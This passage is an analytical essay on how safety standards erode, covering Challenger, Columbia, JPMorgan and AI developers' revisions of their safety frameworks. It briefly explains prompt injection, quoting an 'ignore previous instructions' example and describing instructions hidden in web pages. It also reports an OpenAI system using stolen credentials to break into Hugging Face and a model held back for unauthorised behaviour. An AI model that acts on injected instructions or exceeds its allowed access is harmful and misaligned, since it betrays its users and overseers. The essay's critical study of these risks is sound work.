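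Microsoft first denied this. Its spokesman said that the tests hadn't used any OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first GPT-4 product in early 2023. The company later acknowledged that it had mixed results from an early version of GPT-4 into small tests in India before the board had reviewed it. OpenAI's statement for the original article defended its safety record in general terms and didn't mention the test. Microsoft had written in 2023 that the board reviewed GPT-4, which can be true of the main launch even though the board hadn't cleared the earlier test.

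There were warnings by then. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India seem to have encountered the misbehaving chatbot months before its strange conversations made headlines in the United States. The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had advised against launching too early. The board's discussions aren't public, so we can't tell whether it examined the reports from India and found them tolerable or never seriously considered stopping the launch. Either way, it was in a weaker position than a board that hears about a test beforehand, because refusing would have meant ending a test that was already running and accusing a partner of breaking the rules.

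### Incentives without self-deception

An economist might say that none of this psychology is necessary, because a chair can make a decision that is bad for everyone else without believing anything false. Suppose Calder's chair correctly believes that there is a 20% chance of a serious flaw and a 10% chance that such a flaw would cause a disaster, so the overall chance of disaster is 2%. Refusing will certainly cost her a $50,000 bonus. A disaster would cost her a job worth $1 million to her, but 2% of that is only $20,000, so she signs. If the disaster would cost the public $500 million, the expected harm from signing is $10 million, compared with $2 million for the delay.

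Parts of the JPMorgan case fit this explanation better. Dawn mentions emails in which one of the bank's quantitative engineers explained how to rearrange the modelling to mask the growing risk. According to *JP Morgan manipulated VAR and CRM models at London whale unit*, the trader at the centre of the affair wrote that "there's no hope" while the portfolio kept growing. He continued a failing course of action without having persuaded himself that it would work. Common Dreams thought it more plausible that the bank had knowingly taken more risk and hidden it than that a respected firm had suddenly become incompetent. That may be true of some of the traders, but it's harder to believe of Dimon, who had little to gain from a multibillion-dollar loss and seems to have relied on what his staff told him.

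The accidents Rae and Alexander studied can't show whether people believed they were safe or knowingly took a risk. To infer people's beliefs from their actions, they had to assume that everyone acted reasonably on their beliefs, which rules out knowing negligence from the start. The record may look much the same whether a crew thought the well was sealed or suspected it wasn't but wanted to go home.

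Private estimates would help more. If Calder's members wrote sealed forecasts before the vote and were rewarded for accuracy, a member who was following her incentives would write 20% and then vote to launch. One who had deceived herself would write a much lower number and lose money, as the auditors in the valuation experiment did. The forecasts would need to cover many decisions, because a single low estimate might be correct. Hiding test results from colleagues would also suggest calculation, since people who believe a launch is safe have less reason to hide them. Finally, if the chair's bonus stopped depending on the launch date, a calculating chair should become stricter at the next meeting, while one who had come to believe that twelve days were enough might go on approving.

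## How repeated exceptions become the new standard

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office broke its risk limits hundreds of times in four months, and the bank mostly ignored the breaches. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this pattern the normalisation of deviance, in which a group departs from its own standard, nothing terrible happens, and the group comes to treat the departure as acceptable. She developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The shuttle's records cover nine years of related decisions by the same organisations and the reasons people gave at the time.

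### The seals on Challenger's boosters

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift each space shuttle. The contractor Morton Thiokol made them in segments, and two rubber O-rings, one a backup for the other, sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings, so the original standard allowed no damage.

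In 1977, a test showed that the joints in the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters opened slightly under pressure, although Thiokol, the manufacturer, had calculated that they would close. The second O-ring in a joint could then lose contact with the metal. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He drafted two memos of protest, which his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, found no reply to them. NASA adopted larger rings and thicker shims but kept the basic design.

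In 1980, NASA classified the booster joint as Criticality 1R, for parts that could destroy the shuttle if they failed but had a backup. NASA acknowledged in the entry that the backup, a second ring, might not seal if the first one failed late in the build-up of pressure. After more tests, Marshall accepted in December 1982 that the backup was unreliable and moved the joint to Criticality 1, where a single failure could kill the crew. The Presidential Commission explains that NASA's rules required a waiver for any such part. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed one on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two other officials said its purpose was to let that flight go ahead. Weeks denied this and said that people in the programme considered the booster one of their smallest worries.

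The new category described the danger more accurately but changed little. Several managers continued to expect the second ring to work in all but the worst cases, and some documents at Thiokol and Marshall still had the joint as 1R.

Gas had first eroded an O-ring in November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, and nobody reported it at the top-level review before the third. After a flight in February 1984 damaged two more, NASA had to decide how much erosion it could accept. Thiokol had calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and in the laboratory a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. Relying on that narrow margin, NASA approved the next launch and accepted that some erosion might occur, which changed the standard from no damage to damage below a calculated limit.

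One of NASA's safety checks was making the damage more common. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the rings to check for leaks, and the air could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings from the flame. As NASA raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 pounds per square inch to 100 and then 200, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Staff at both organisations knew this, but they kept the higher pressure because at lower pressures the putty could hide a ring that wasn't sealing.

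In January 1985, a shuttle launched with its booster joints at 53°F, the coldest yet. Soot got past the first O-ring in two of the joints between segments, and heat reached a second O-ring for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall that the same could happen on the next flight, and that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". At the top-level review in February, the reasons given for accepting it included "redundancy", which NASA had officially ruled out two years earlier.

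When Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from a flight that April, it found that the first ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. The second ring had also eroded. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded with a launch constraint, a formal marker for a problem that staff must resolve, or give sufficient reason to set aside, before the next flight. He then waived it for every later flight, including *Challenger*'s last. He told the commission that the constraint required his team to show, at each review, that recent damage was still within its "experience base". Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested that if the calculation had failed for one type of joint, nobody should have trusted it for the other. Mulloy replied that the team had traced the failure to a leak test at too low a pressure and had since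 corrected the test.

### The night before the launch

Thiokol's engineers had one strong reason to fear the cold. In 1985 they had squeezed O-rings between metal plates and then moved the plates apart, as the joint would move at ignition. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

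The forecast for *Challenger*'s launch was far colder than for any earlier launch. The Presidential Commission recounts that Thiokol, in its first written recommendation, advised against launching below 53°F. The joint that failed was about 31°F at launch. Managers at Marshall objected to the recommendation, and Thiokol's management reversed its position, though its engineers still opposed the launch. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that they had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, whereas in earlier reviews those who wanted to fly had to prove it safe. The officials who made the final decision did not know about the dispute.

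The earlier exceptions had made the engineers' task harder. Everyone in the discussion had accepted eroded O-rings on previous flights, so the engineers had to show that cold would cause worse damage than NASA already tolerated. Their only evidence was a few cold flights and some bench tests. Even their 53°F limit came from precedent, since it was the temperature of the coldest previous flight, which had alarmed them.

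### Whether anyone knowingly gambled

Vaughan came to think that NASA managers had mostly followed safety rules, though she began her research suspecting that they had broken them to keep to the schedule. Even a waiver was an official procedure, with forms, technical reasons and signatures. In her account, the engineers and managers had judged the risk acceptable at each earlier step, and they started the next judgement from there. They didn't believe they were trading lives for a launch date. This differs from cognitive dissonance, because people who think they are complying have no breach to feel uncomfortable about.

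Vaughan also blames what she calls structural secrecy, which *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes as a lack of communication between NASA's layers of administration. The commission's interviews fit this description. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, said he would have insisted on a new design if he had known in 1982 that the seal had no reliable backup. John Young, the chief astronaut, said nobody he knew had heard of the problem.

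The claim that people followed the rules needs some qualification, because they kept some procedures and neglected others. Representatives of the responsible board signed the 1983 waiver, but staff handled it outside the board's formal process. NASA also required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, which apparently never learned of this one. The 1981 erosion never received the tracking number that other anomalies did. These lapses don't show that anyone knowingly gambled.

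If Vaughan is even partly right, honest and careful members would not be enough to protect Calder's committee. Each member could compare a request with the last approval, find only a small difference, and sign in good faith.

### Columbia's foam and its waivers

On 1 February 2003, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up during re-entry, killing its seven crew members. At launch, a piece of insulating foam had broken off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. NASA's design rules prohibited the tank from shedding such debris. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that debris had still damaged the shuttle on every flight, starting with the first in 1981, after which NASA had to replace more than 300 heat-protection tiles.

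At first, NASA treated a large loss of foam as an in-flight anomaly, which it had to resolve or prove harmless before the next launch. In 1983, foam came off the bipod ramp, a thick wedge near one of the struts that attach the shuttle to the tank. NASA closed the anomaly after repairing the tiles, with no record that anyone had corrected the cause. In 1992, one office closed a similar case as an "accepted flight risk" while another called it "not a flight or safety issue". Managers gradually came to use the two phrases almost interchangeably, although only the first means that there is a danger. Also in 1992, NASA for the first time launched a shuttle before closing the previous foam anomaly. By 1993, staff were describing foam debris as "in-family", meaning within their experience.

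In October 2002, bipod foam gouged the insulation on one of the boosters. This time, managers didn't classify the loss as an anomaly. They asked the tank project to find the cause, but let the deadline slip until after the next two flights, the second of which was *Columbia*'s. The tank project justified flying in the meantime by claiming that the bipod ramp's design hadn't changed, which was false, and that experienced workers had applied the foam, which had no bearing on whether it would fall off. NASA's safety office put the chance of keeping the foam in place at 99%. The board later estimated that the left ramp lost foam on about one flight in ten.

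Once *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a safety problem without the pictures they needed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that "NASA inverted this burden of proof." The manager who chaired the mission's meetings looked up the reasoning that had justified flying after the October strike and called it "lousy" in an email. In 1988, after debris hit the shuttle *Atlantis*, mission control had told the crew on the second day to inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm. The strike on *Columbia* came after fourteen more years of safe returns. *Columbia* had no arm on board, but managers also declined to have the crew look for damage any other way.

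The board also found that NASA's list of critical items contained 5,396 hazards, 4,222 of which involved parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle and its crew. Of those 4,222, 3,233 had waivers, or about 77%. More than 36% of the waivers, at least 1,160, had gone ten years without a review. NASA granted a waiver whenever it couldn't redesign or replace a part, and some parts of a spacecraft can't have a backup, so the total doesn't prove carelessness. The age of the waivers is more worrying. A waiver from 1992 reflected what engineers knew then, and without a review, nobody would know whether a decade of flights had confirmed or undermined their reasoning.

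### What a run of successes can show

The 24 shuttle flights before *Challenger*'s final launch all returned safely. Like Calder's three shortened tests, those flights were weaker evidence of safety than they looked.

If the flights were independent and equally risky, the loss rate p that would produce 24 safe flights only one time in twenty satisfies (1 − p)²⁴ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 11.7% per flight. This is the 95% upper bound on the risk. It isn't the most likely value, and good engineering tests could justify a much lower estimate. But the flight record alone could not rule out a chance of disaster greater than one in ten per flight.

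Even a longer record of safe flights gives less assurance than people expect. The October 2002 slides cited 112 flights without serious damage from foam, which gives an upper bound on the risk of about 2.6% per flight. NASA was then trying to fit ten launches into less than sixteen months. If the risk were that high, the chance of losing at least one shuttle in ten flights would be about 23%.

NASA had also learned less about large pieces of foam than the figure of 112 suggests, because a flight on which the ramp stays intact gives no evidence about what happens when it breaks. Before *Columbia*'s last launch, NASA knew of four flights on which the ramp had lost foam, and the board later found two more in old images. With six harmless losses, the upper bound on the chance that the next one destroys the shuttle is 39%. This is only a rough illustration, since the pieces differed in size and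 some probably missed the shuttle altogether, but the number of relevant trials is much closer to six than to 112.

The calculation is also valid only if the next flight resembles the earlier ones. *Challenger*'s joint was 22 degrees colder than on any earlier launch, so even a thousand safe launches in warm weather would have been little evidence that this one would be safe. Many of the shuttle's successful flights also produced evidence of danger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board quotes Richard Feynman, a physicist on the *Challenger* commission, who said of the rings, "Erosion was a clue that something was wrong." NASA counted a flight with a burnt seal as one more safe flight, when it could have counted it as a partial failure.

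### Measuring each step from the last

Suppose Calder lets its committee shorten the outside test by up to 10% of the current standard whenever there is a good reason. The first exception cuts the test from 30 days to 27. If 27 days then becomes the standard, the second cuts it to 24.3. After ten such exceptions, the test lasts about 10.5 days, or 35% of its original length, even though no single decision removed more than three days. If the committee had instead limited the total reduction to 10% of the original 30 days, the test could never have fallen below 27.

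Mulloy's "experience base" worked similarly, but without even a 10% limit. Once a shuttle had survived a kind of damage, managers added it to the experience against which they judged later damage. This is erosion in the strict sense, because NASA kept receiving new evidence about the risk, and most of it should have made the agency more cautious.

In 2009, Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman reported four laboratory studies of whether people overlook dishonesty that grows in small steps. Participants checked other people's work, for example by approving or rejecting estimates of the money in a jar. They objected less often when the estimates became dishonest gradually than when they did so all at once, apparently partly because they hadn't noticed the change. Harvard University revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding that she had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies,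 so the result needs support from researchers independent of her.

In four experiments published in 2015, David Welsh and three colleagues found that people whose opportunities to cheat grew over several rounds cheated more than people who suddenly faced a large temptation. Moral disengagement helped explain the difference, and encouraging participants to focus on avoiding bad outcomes narrowed the gap.

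Both sets of experiments are about cheating, where the right answer is clear and the steps all happen in a single session. Calder's committee would make disputed technical judgements months apart, perhaps with new members each time. Drift could be harder to notice there because fewer people would remember the original rule, or easier because a new member might read the rule and ask why nobody follows it.

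### Two other accounts of drift

Standards can also slip without anyone treating an earlier exception as a precedent. In 1997, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described work as taking place within three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if work crosses the first, staff have more work than they can bear if it crosses the second, and accidents happen if it crosses the third. Managers push work away from the first boundary by cutting costs, and staff push it away from the second by finding easier methods. Both pressures tend to move work towards the third boundary, which is usually the hardest to see, and this can happen without anyone changing their beliefs about the risk.

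Scott Snook, a former American army officer, proposed a theory of practical drift in *Friendly Fire* (2000). He studied a 1994 incident over northern Iraq in which two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters, killing 26 people. Snook argued that each unit had adapted the official procedures to suit its daily work. The helicopter crews, for example, routinely entered the area before the fighters had swept it, although the general rule required fighters to go first. These habits caused no trouble until the units had to rely on one another, and each assumed that the others were following the original rules. Snook's theory is close to decoupling, in which formal policy and actual practice differ for a long time, but he focused mainly on the moment when the gap becomes dangerous.

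| Theory | What drives the change | How it might appear at Calder |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation of deviance (Vaughan) | People judge each departure against those they have already accepted | The committee defends a ten-day test by citing a safe launch after twelve |
| Migration towards the boundary (Rasmussen) | Constant pressure to save money and effort | Tests get shorter whenever budgets tighten, whether or not anyone mentions an earlier exception |
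| Practical drift (Snook) | Separate teams adapt the rules to their own work | Testers stop early because they think the monitoring staff will cover the gap, and the monitoring staff think the testers finished |

All three processes could happen in the same company, but a reviewer would need to check for each one differently. For Vaughan's, the reviewer would read the reasons given in past waivers and count how often they cite earlier ones. For Rasmussen's, the reviewer would compare the length of tests with budgets and deadlines. Snook's would be the hardest to find in Calder's files, because people don't request waivers for their habits. The reviewer would have to watch the teams at work and ask each one what it thinks the others do.

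### Objections to theories of drift

Vaughan, Snook and the *Columbia* board all started with an accident and worked backwards, as Rae and Alexander did, so their cases can't show how often drift ends in disaster. Even within NASA, which had more than 3,000 waivers, whichever part eventually failed would probably have had a history of warnings and acceptances. Investigators would have written about that part, and the waivers that never mattered would have attracted no attention.

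Warnings also look clearer once the outcome is known. In her later comparison of the two accidents, Vaughan writes that the earlier decisions were "littered with early warning signs". The temperature data show how hard these signs could be to read at the time. In the Presidential Commission's table of flights, all four earlier launches with joints below 65°F had some damage or sign of heat at the seals, compared with about half of the twenty warmer ones. This looks like a strong reason not to launch in the cold, but the pattern is much weaker among flights from February 1984 on, when NASA was testing the joints between segments for leaks at 200 pounds per square inch, more than on nearly all earlier flights. Of the fifteen flights that came back in that period, all four cold ones and eight of the eleven warm ones had damage or signs of heat. Someone looking only at these counts could reasonably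 have blamed the leak test. The bench tests on cold rubber were better evidence, because they isolated the effect of temperature.

Other critics think Vaughan is too lenient towards the managers. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that she should have explained the decision to launch by power rather than culture, since managers had overruled engineers who told them not to launch. The commission also judged the managers more harshly than she did. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission concluded that managers there and at Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and failed to tell senior officials or act promptly.

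The evidence of schedule pressure is strong for *Columbia*. NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Some senior managers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that there was no undue pressure, but many of the staff said there was, and the board believed the staff. The board also concluded that constraints on NASA, not all of its own making, had contributed to both the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents, and told the White House and Congress to accept responsibility for their decisions.

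Vaughan doesn't deny that NASA was under pressure, but she argues that schedules and budgets had become so routine that engineers took them into account without feeling that they were compromising. The *Columbia* board adopted her term, but this isn't independent confirmation, because Vaughan largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. The dispute matters because the two explanations call for different remedies. If a chief executive is pressuring Calder's committee, protecting its members from him should help. If the members sincerely believe that twelve days are normal, they would keep approving short tests after he left, and somebody would have to make them re-examine why the rule said thirty. The launch-eve argument over *Challenger* seems to have involved both causes, since managers applied pressure that evening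 and years of accepted damage made their position sound reasonable.

### An argument about prompt injection

Willison (2025) quotes an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that applies Vaughan's idea to AI products. The essay is about prompt injection, in which someone writes text that tricks a language model into doing something it would normally refuse to do. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) compares this to a drive-through customer who orders a burger and then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the cash drawer. The worker would refuse, but a language model may comply. The attack can also be indirect, as when an attacker hides instructions in a web page that an AI assistant reads while working for someone else.

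Rehberger argues that companies know a model won't always follow its instructions, especially when someone is attacking it, but increasingly let it take actions with real consequences. Most of the time nothing goes wrong. The companies then become less careful or remove the human check because "it worked last time", and mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. Willison similarly worried that nobody would take the weakness seriously until it caused an economic loss large enough to make headlines.

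A record without incidents is even weaker evidence of safety here than it was for the shuttle. The calculation for 24 flights assumed that each carried the same risk, but attackers can wait until an assistant has access to something worth stealing. A company might see no attacks for a year because its product was safe, because nobody had yet bothered to attack it, or because the company had failed to notice the attacks.

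Rehberger's case is still an argument by analogy. The passage Willison quotes doesn't count how many products have dropped a human check, or show that they did so because of a string of successes. Normalisation of deviance requires a standard that the group once held. NASA had written down that its seals should not erode and its tank should not shed debris, whereas a company that never promised to have a person check the assistant's actions may have accepted the risk openly from the start. It might have decided, perhaps correctly, that the assistant was useful enough to justify occasional failures. To test Rehberger's claim, a researcher could take successive versions of one product, list the actions that needed human approval in each, and examine the company's evidence for each removal from the list. If the only evidence was that nobody had complained, the comparison with the O-rings would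 be fair.

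## What AI developers have done with their own frameworks

AI developers publish their safety frameworks, so outsiders can compare successive versions and see which protections a developer has removed. Anthropic's record is unusually detailed, with nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023 and a changelog of them all in the latest. This detail also makes the company easy to criticise, whereas a developer that publishes less can look more consistent than it is.

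Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's announcements give its reasons for the main changes but don't describe what the board or the Trust thought of them.

### Four lapses and a looser rulebook

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four lapses. One was the round of tests it finished three days late. In another, staff had replaced the placeholder tasks in a test of how well models work on their own, although one reading of the policy required the company to amend the text first. Staff had also run some tests without basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, they hadn't designed the tests to show that a model was at least a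 sixfold increase in scale away from a dangerous capability, which was the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk.

The developer responded to the missing techniques by starting to track such gaps. In the other three cases, it changed the rules, and none of the three would have been a lapse under the new version. That version, which took effect the same day, allowed six months between tests instead of three, stopped specifying the tests in advance and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates.

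The old rules may still have been bad ones. Anthropic argued that the science of testing was too immature to support a precise margin, and if so, nobody could have kept its promise. But the same uncertainty could have justified a larger margin, and Anthropic used it only to argue for flexibility. The new version also tightened the policy in places, adding a threshold for models that can significantly speed up AI development and requiring internal critique and outside expert input on the company's assessments. Outsiders know about the lapses only because Anthropic disclosed them.

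In a less noticed change in March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise about its AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which group its safeguards by strictness, with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2. It had promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, but said it dropped this because dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups. The changelog records the decision, but the summary on Anthropic's updates page mentions only the new commitment to reconsider all the thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. When Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards two months later, ASL-4 was still largely undefined. The difficulty of meeting those undefined higher levels later became one of its main reasons for rewriting the whole policy.

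### A footnote changed before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. A footnote listed attackers the standard didn't have to stop, and until May 2025 the only insiders it explicitly included were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. An expert employee who stole the weights for money would now fall outside the standard. Eight days after the change, the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

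Anthropic called this a minor revision, published a redline and gave its reasons. It argued that the biological and chemical danger it was concerned about required many people to have access to an unguarded model. It considered this more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any request, than from theft of the weights. Few employees could carry out such a theft, so Anthropic thought they hardly affected the risk. For its threshold on automated AI research, its main worry was a model sabotaging work inside the company, which also doesn't require theft.

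Anthropic's argument that jailbreaks are the main danger is about the risk itself, which counts in its favour, although Anthropic cited no new finding. The company could have made this argument much earlier. It revised the same standard in October 2024 to clarify which attackers were in scope, but made the wider exclusion of insiders only days before a launch. Anthropic did better on consistency, because it built filters that check both what users ask and what the model answers, as it should have if jailbreaks are the main danger. It didn't replace the lost protection against insiders, though it didn't need to if its argument is correct.

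The change could be adaptation, but its timing is a good reason for someone outside Anthropic to check the argument. An outsider can't tell from the published documents whether the company's security would have met the old standard on release day. If it would have, the amendment made no difference to the launch, but otherwise the company was in compliance only because the standard had been changed.

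### The end of the unilateral pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended Anthropic's promise to keep that commitment regardless of what its rivals did. It turned the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, and the company says it "cannot commit to following" them alone.

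Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay when it is ahead. If it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses as soon as Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

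In its announcement, Anthropic defended the rewrite by reviewing what it had hoped the first policy would do. It thought some of those hopes had been met. Staff had built better filters because they needed to comply with the policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had begun to require such frameworks.

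Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would give it clear evidence to take to governments and other companies. Instead, its models entered what it called a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, they passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a pass didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, but it had a weak case for asking anyone else to do the same.

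Governments had also moved slowly, particularly in Washington, where the emphasis had shifted to competitiveness and growth. The safeguards Anthropic had in mind for the most capable models might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy and said it preferred to restructure the policy openly before reaching those levels.

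Anthropic has replaced the old promise with Risk Reports, published every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists dated goals. It publicly grades its progress on these goals but doesn't treat them as binding. It says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it can't reach it.

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic gave a personal defence of the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He also conceded that the policy had been easy to read as an attempt by Anthropic to bind itself. Anthropic had given that warning, but the original 2023 exception covered only an extreme emergency.

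Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the old promises, and that abandoning them would make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other's commitments. He credited Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, given that it wasn't going to keep the promises. In a companion post, he described the new policy as a plan of action, because Anthropic can change it at any time and readers have to trust the company's judgement. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* quoted a spokesperson as saying that Anthropic had told people from the beginning that it would need to revise the policy rapidly. The newspaper also relayed reports that a safety researcher, Mrinank Sharma, had left the company partly because of changes to its safety policy.

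None of Anthropic's reasons is evidence that dangerous models have become less dangerous. The ambiguity of the tests is a real discovery, but it concerns how well anyone can measure the risk. The other two reasons are that governments didn't help and that compliance would be very hard. Version 3.0 therefore looks like erosion by the definition used so far, unless the reports and goals protect people as well as the promise did. How much the promise protected anyone depends on whether Anthropic would have kept it, which nobody can check now. If the company would have abandoned it at the first serious test, the new text is mostly a more honest description of what was already true.

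The timing supports both a favourable and an unfavourable reading of the rewrite. Anthropic rewrote the policy before it reached the higher levels, as it said. But two weeks earlier it had written that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Amodei later disclosed that Anthropic also had its first Mythos-class models, a more powerful generation, in February. No public evidence connects these models to the rewrite, but the decision-makers had a much better idea of what Anthropic might soon have to give up under the old rules than the people who wrote those rules in 2023.

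### Adjustments since February

Anthropic has amended the policy four more times. The amendments include the April clarifications, the Trust's new powers, and a statement in version 3.1 that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it.

On 26 May, shortly before it made Mythos-class models generally available, Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model now crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it instead of recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic said the new wording tracked the danger more closely. It published a redline, so experts can judge whether the threshold has become harder to reach.

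The July version narrowed the threshold for automated AI research, or at least settled an open question in favour of a narrower reading. If a chip shortage halved the usual speed of AI progress and AI tools doubled it again, progress would continue at its usual speed, with half of it coming from the tools. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't cross the threshold, because a steady pace gives no reason to expect the runaway acceleration that the threshold is meant to detect. That reading is sensible, but it means that AI could do a large part of the research without crossing the threshold.

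The same version reduced the number of employees entitled to see unredacted Risk Reports. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read them. Anthropic now promises to show them to at least 200 people and to give the rest a lightly redacted version. It cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material. In return, it must now disclose the existence of every redaction in the public version. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on these changes, so readers don't have to compare versions of the policy to find them.

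The research threshold may soon matter. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the autumn and interviewed its staff. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI itself. Anthropic's threshold also involves a doubling of the rate of progress, but it covers overall capability and compares the current rate with the fastest the company has seen, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models. METR's figure therefore doesn't show whether the threshold has been met. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy by 19 November.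 This is weak evidence, because an AI system wrote the Swedish article from the newspaper's headline and opening lines.

Some of the new, non-binding goals have produced results. In February, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways past its own chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, combined. The target date was 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete on 6 October, after the company compared an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September. The target wasn't an easy one, as Anthropic had claimed only moderate confidence that it would succeed. But the company graded its own work, and meeting this goal doesn't show what it would do if a goal conflicted with a launch.

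### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting on their own. OpenAI would release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower. In version 2, from April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, which it said it would handle through its usage rules and guidelines for model behaviour. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to further research and added the clause that allows it to respond to less careful competitors. It replaced the limit on release with a requirement that safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm. This requirement leaves more room for judgement than a maximum score, although OpenAI had also set the scores itself.

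In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks and tightened its security after the attack. The pause covered part of its training, and OpenAI also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, until 28 August.

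Four days later, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks. It then began giving selected organisations access, and said only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership were responsible for these decisions.

OpenAI had promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards for that development. It paused before it announced the designation, which suggests that it acted before its framework required it to. But to judge whether it kept the promise, an outsider would need to know when staff first thought the model might be Critical, what training continued during the partial pause, and whether the safeguards were ready before the large run restarted.

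OpenAI's planned rewrite of the framework will also deserve close scrutiny, because if it loosens the rules for Critical models, OpenAI will have made that change when such a model was already on the market.

OpenAI's handling of its next model is the best evidence that its safety commitments haven't simply eroded. On 28 September, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, the company halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns. It said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Stopping a finished product in a very competitive market is what Calder's committee finds so hard. The decision seems to have depended more on leaders' judgement and willingness to listen to their researchers than on a written rule, because unauthorised behaviour isn't one of the three categories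 that trigger safeguards under the 2025 framework. A future leadership could therefore decide differently without breaching the framework.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

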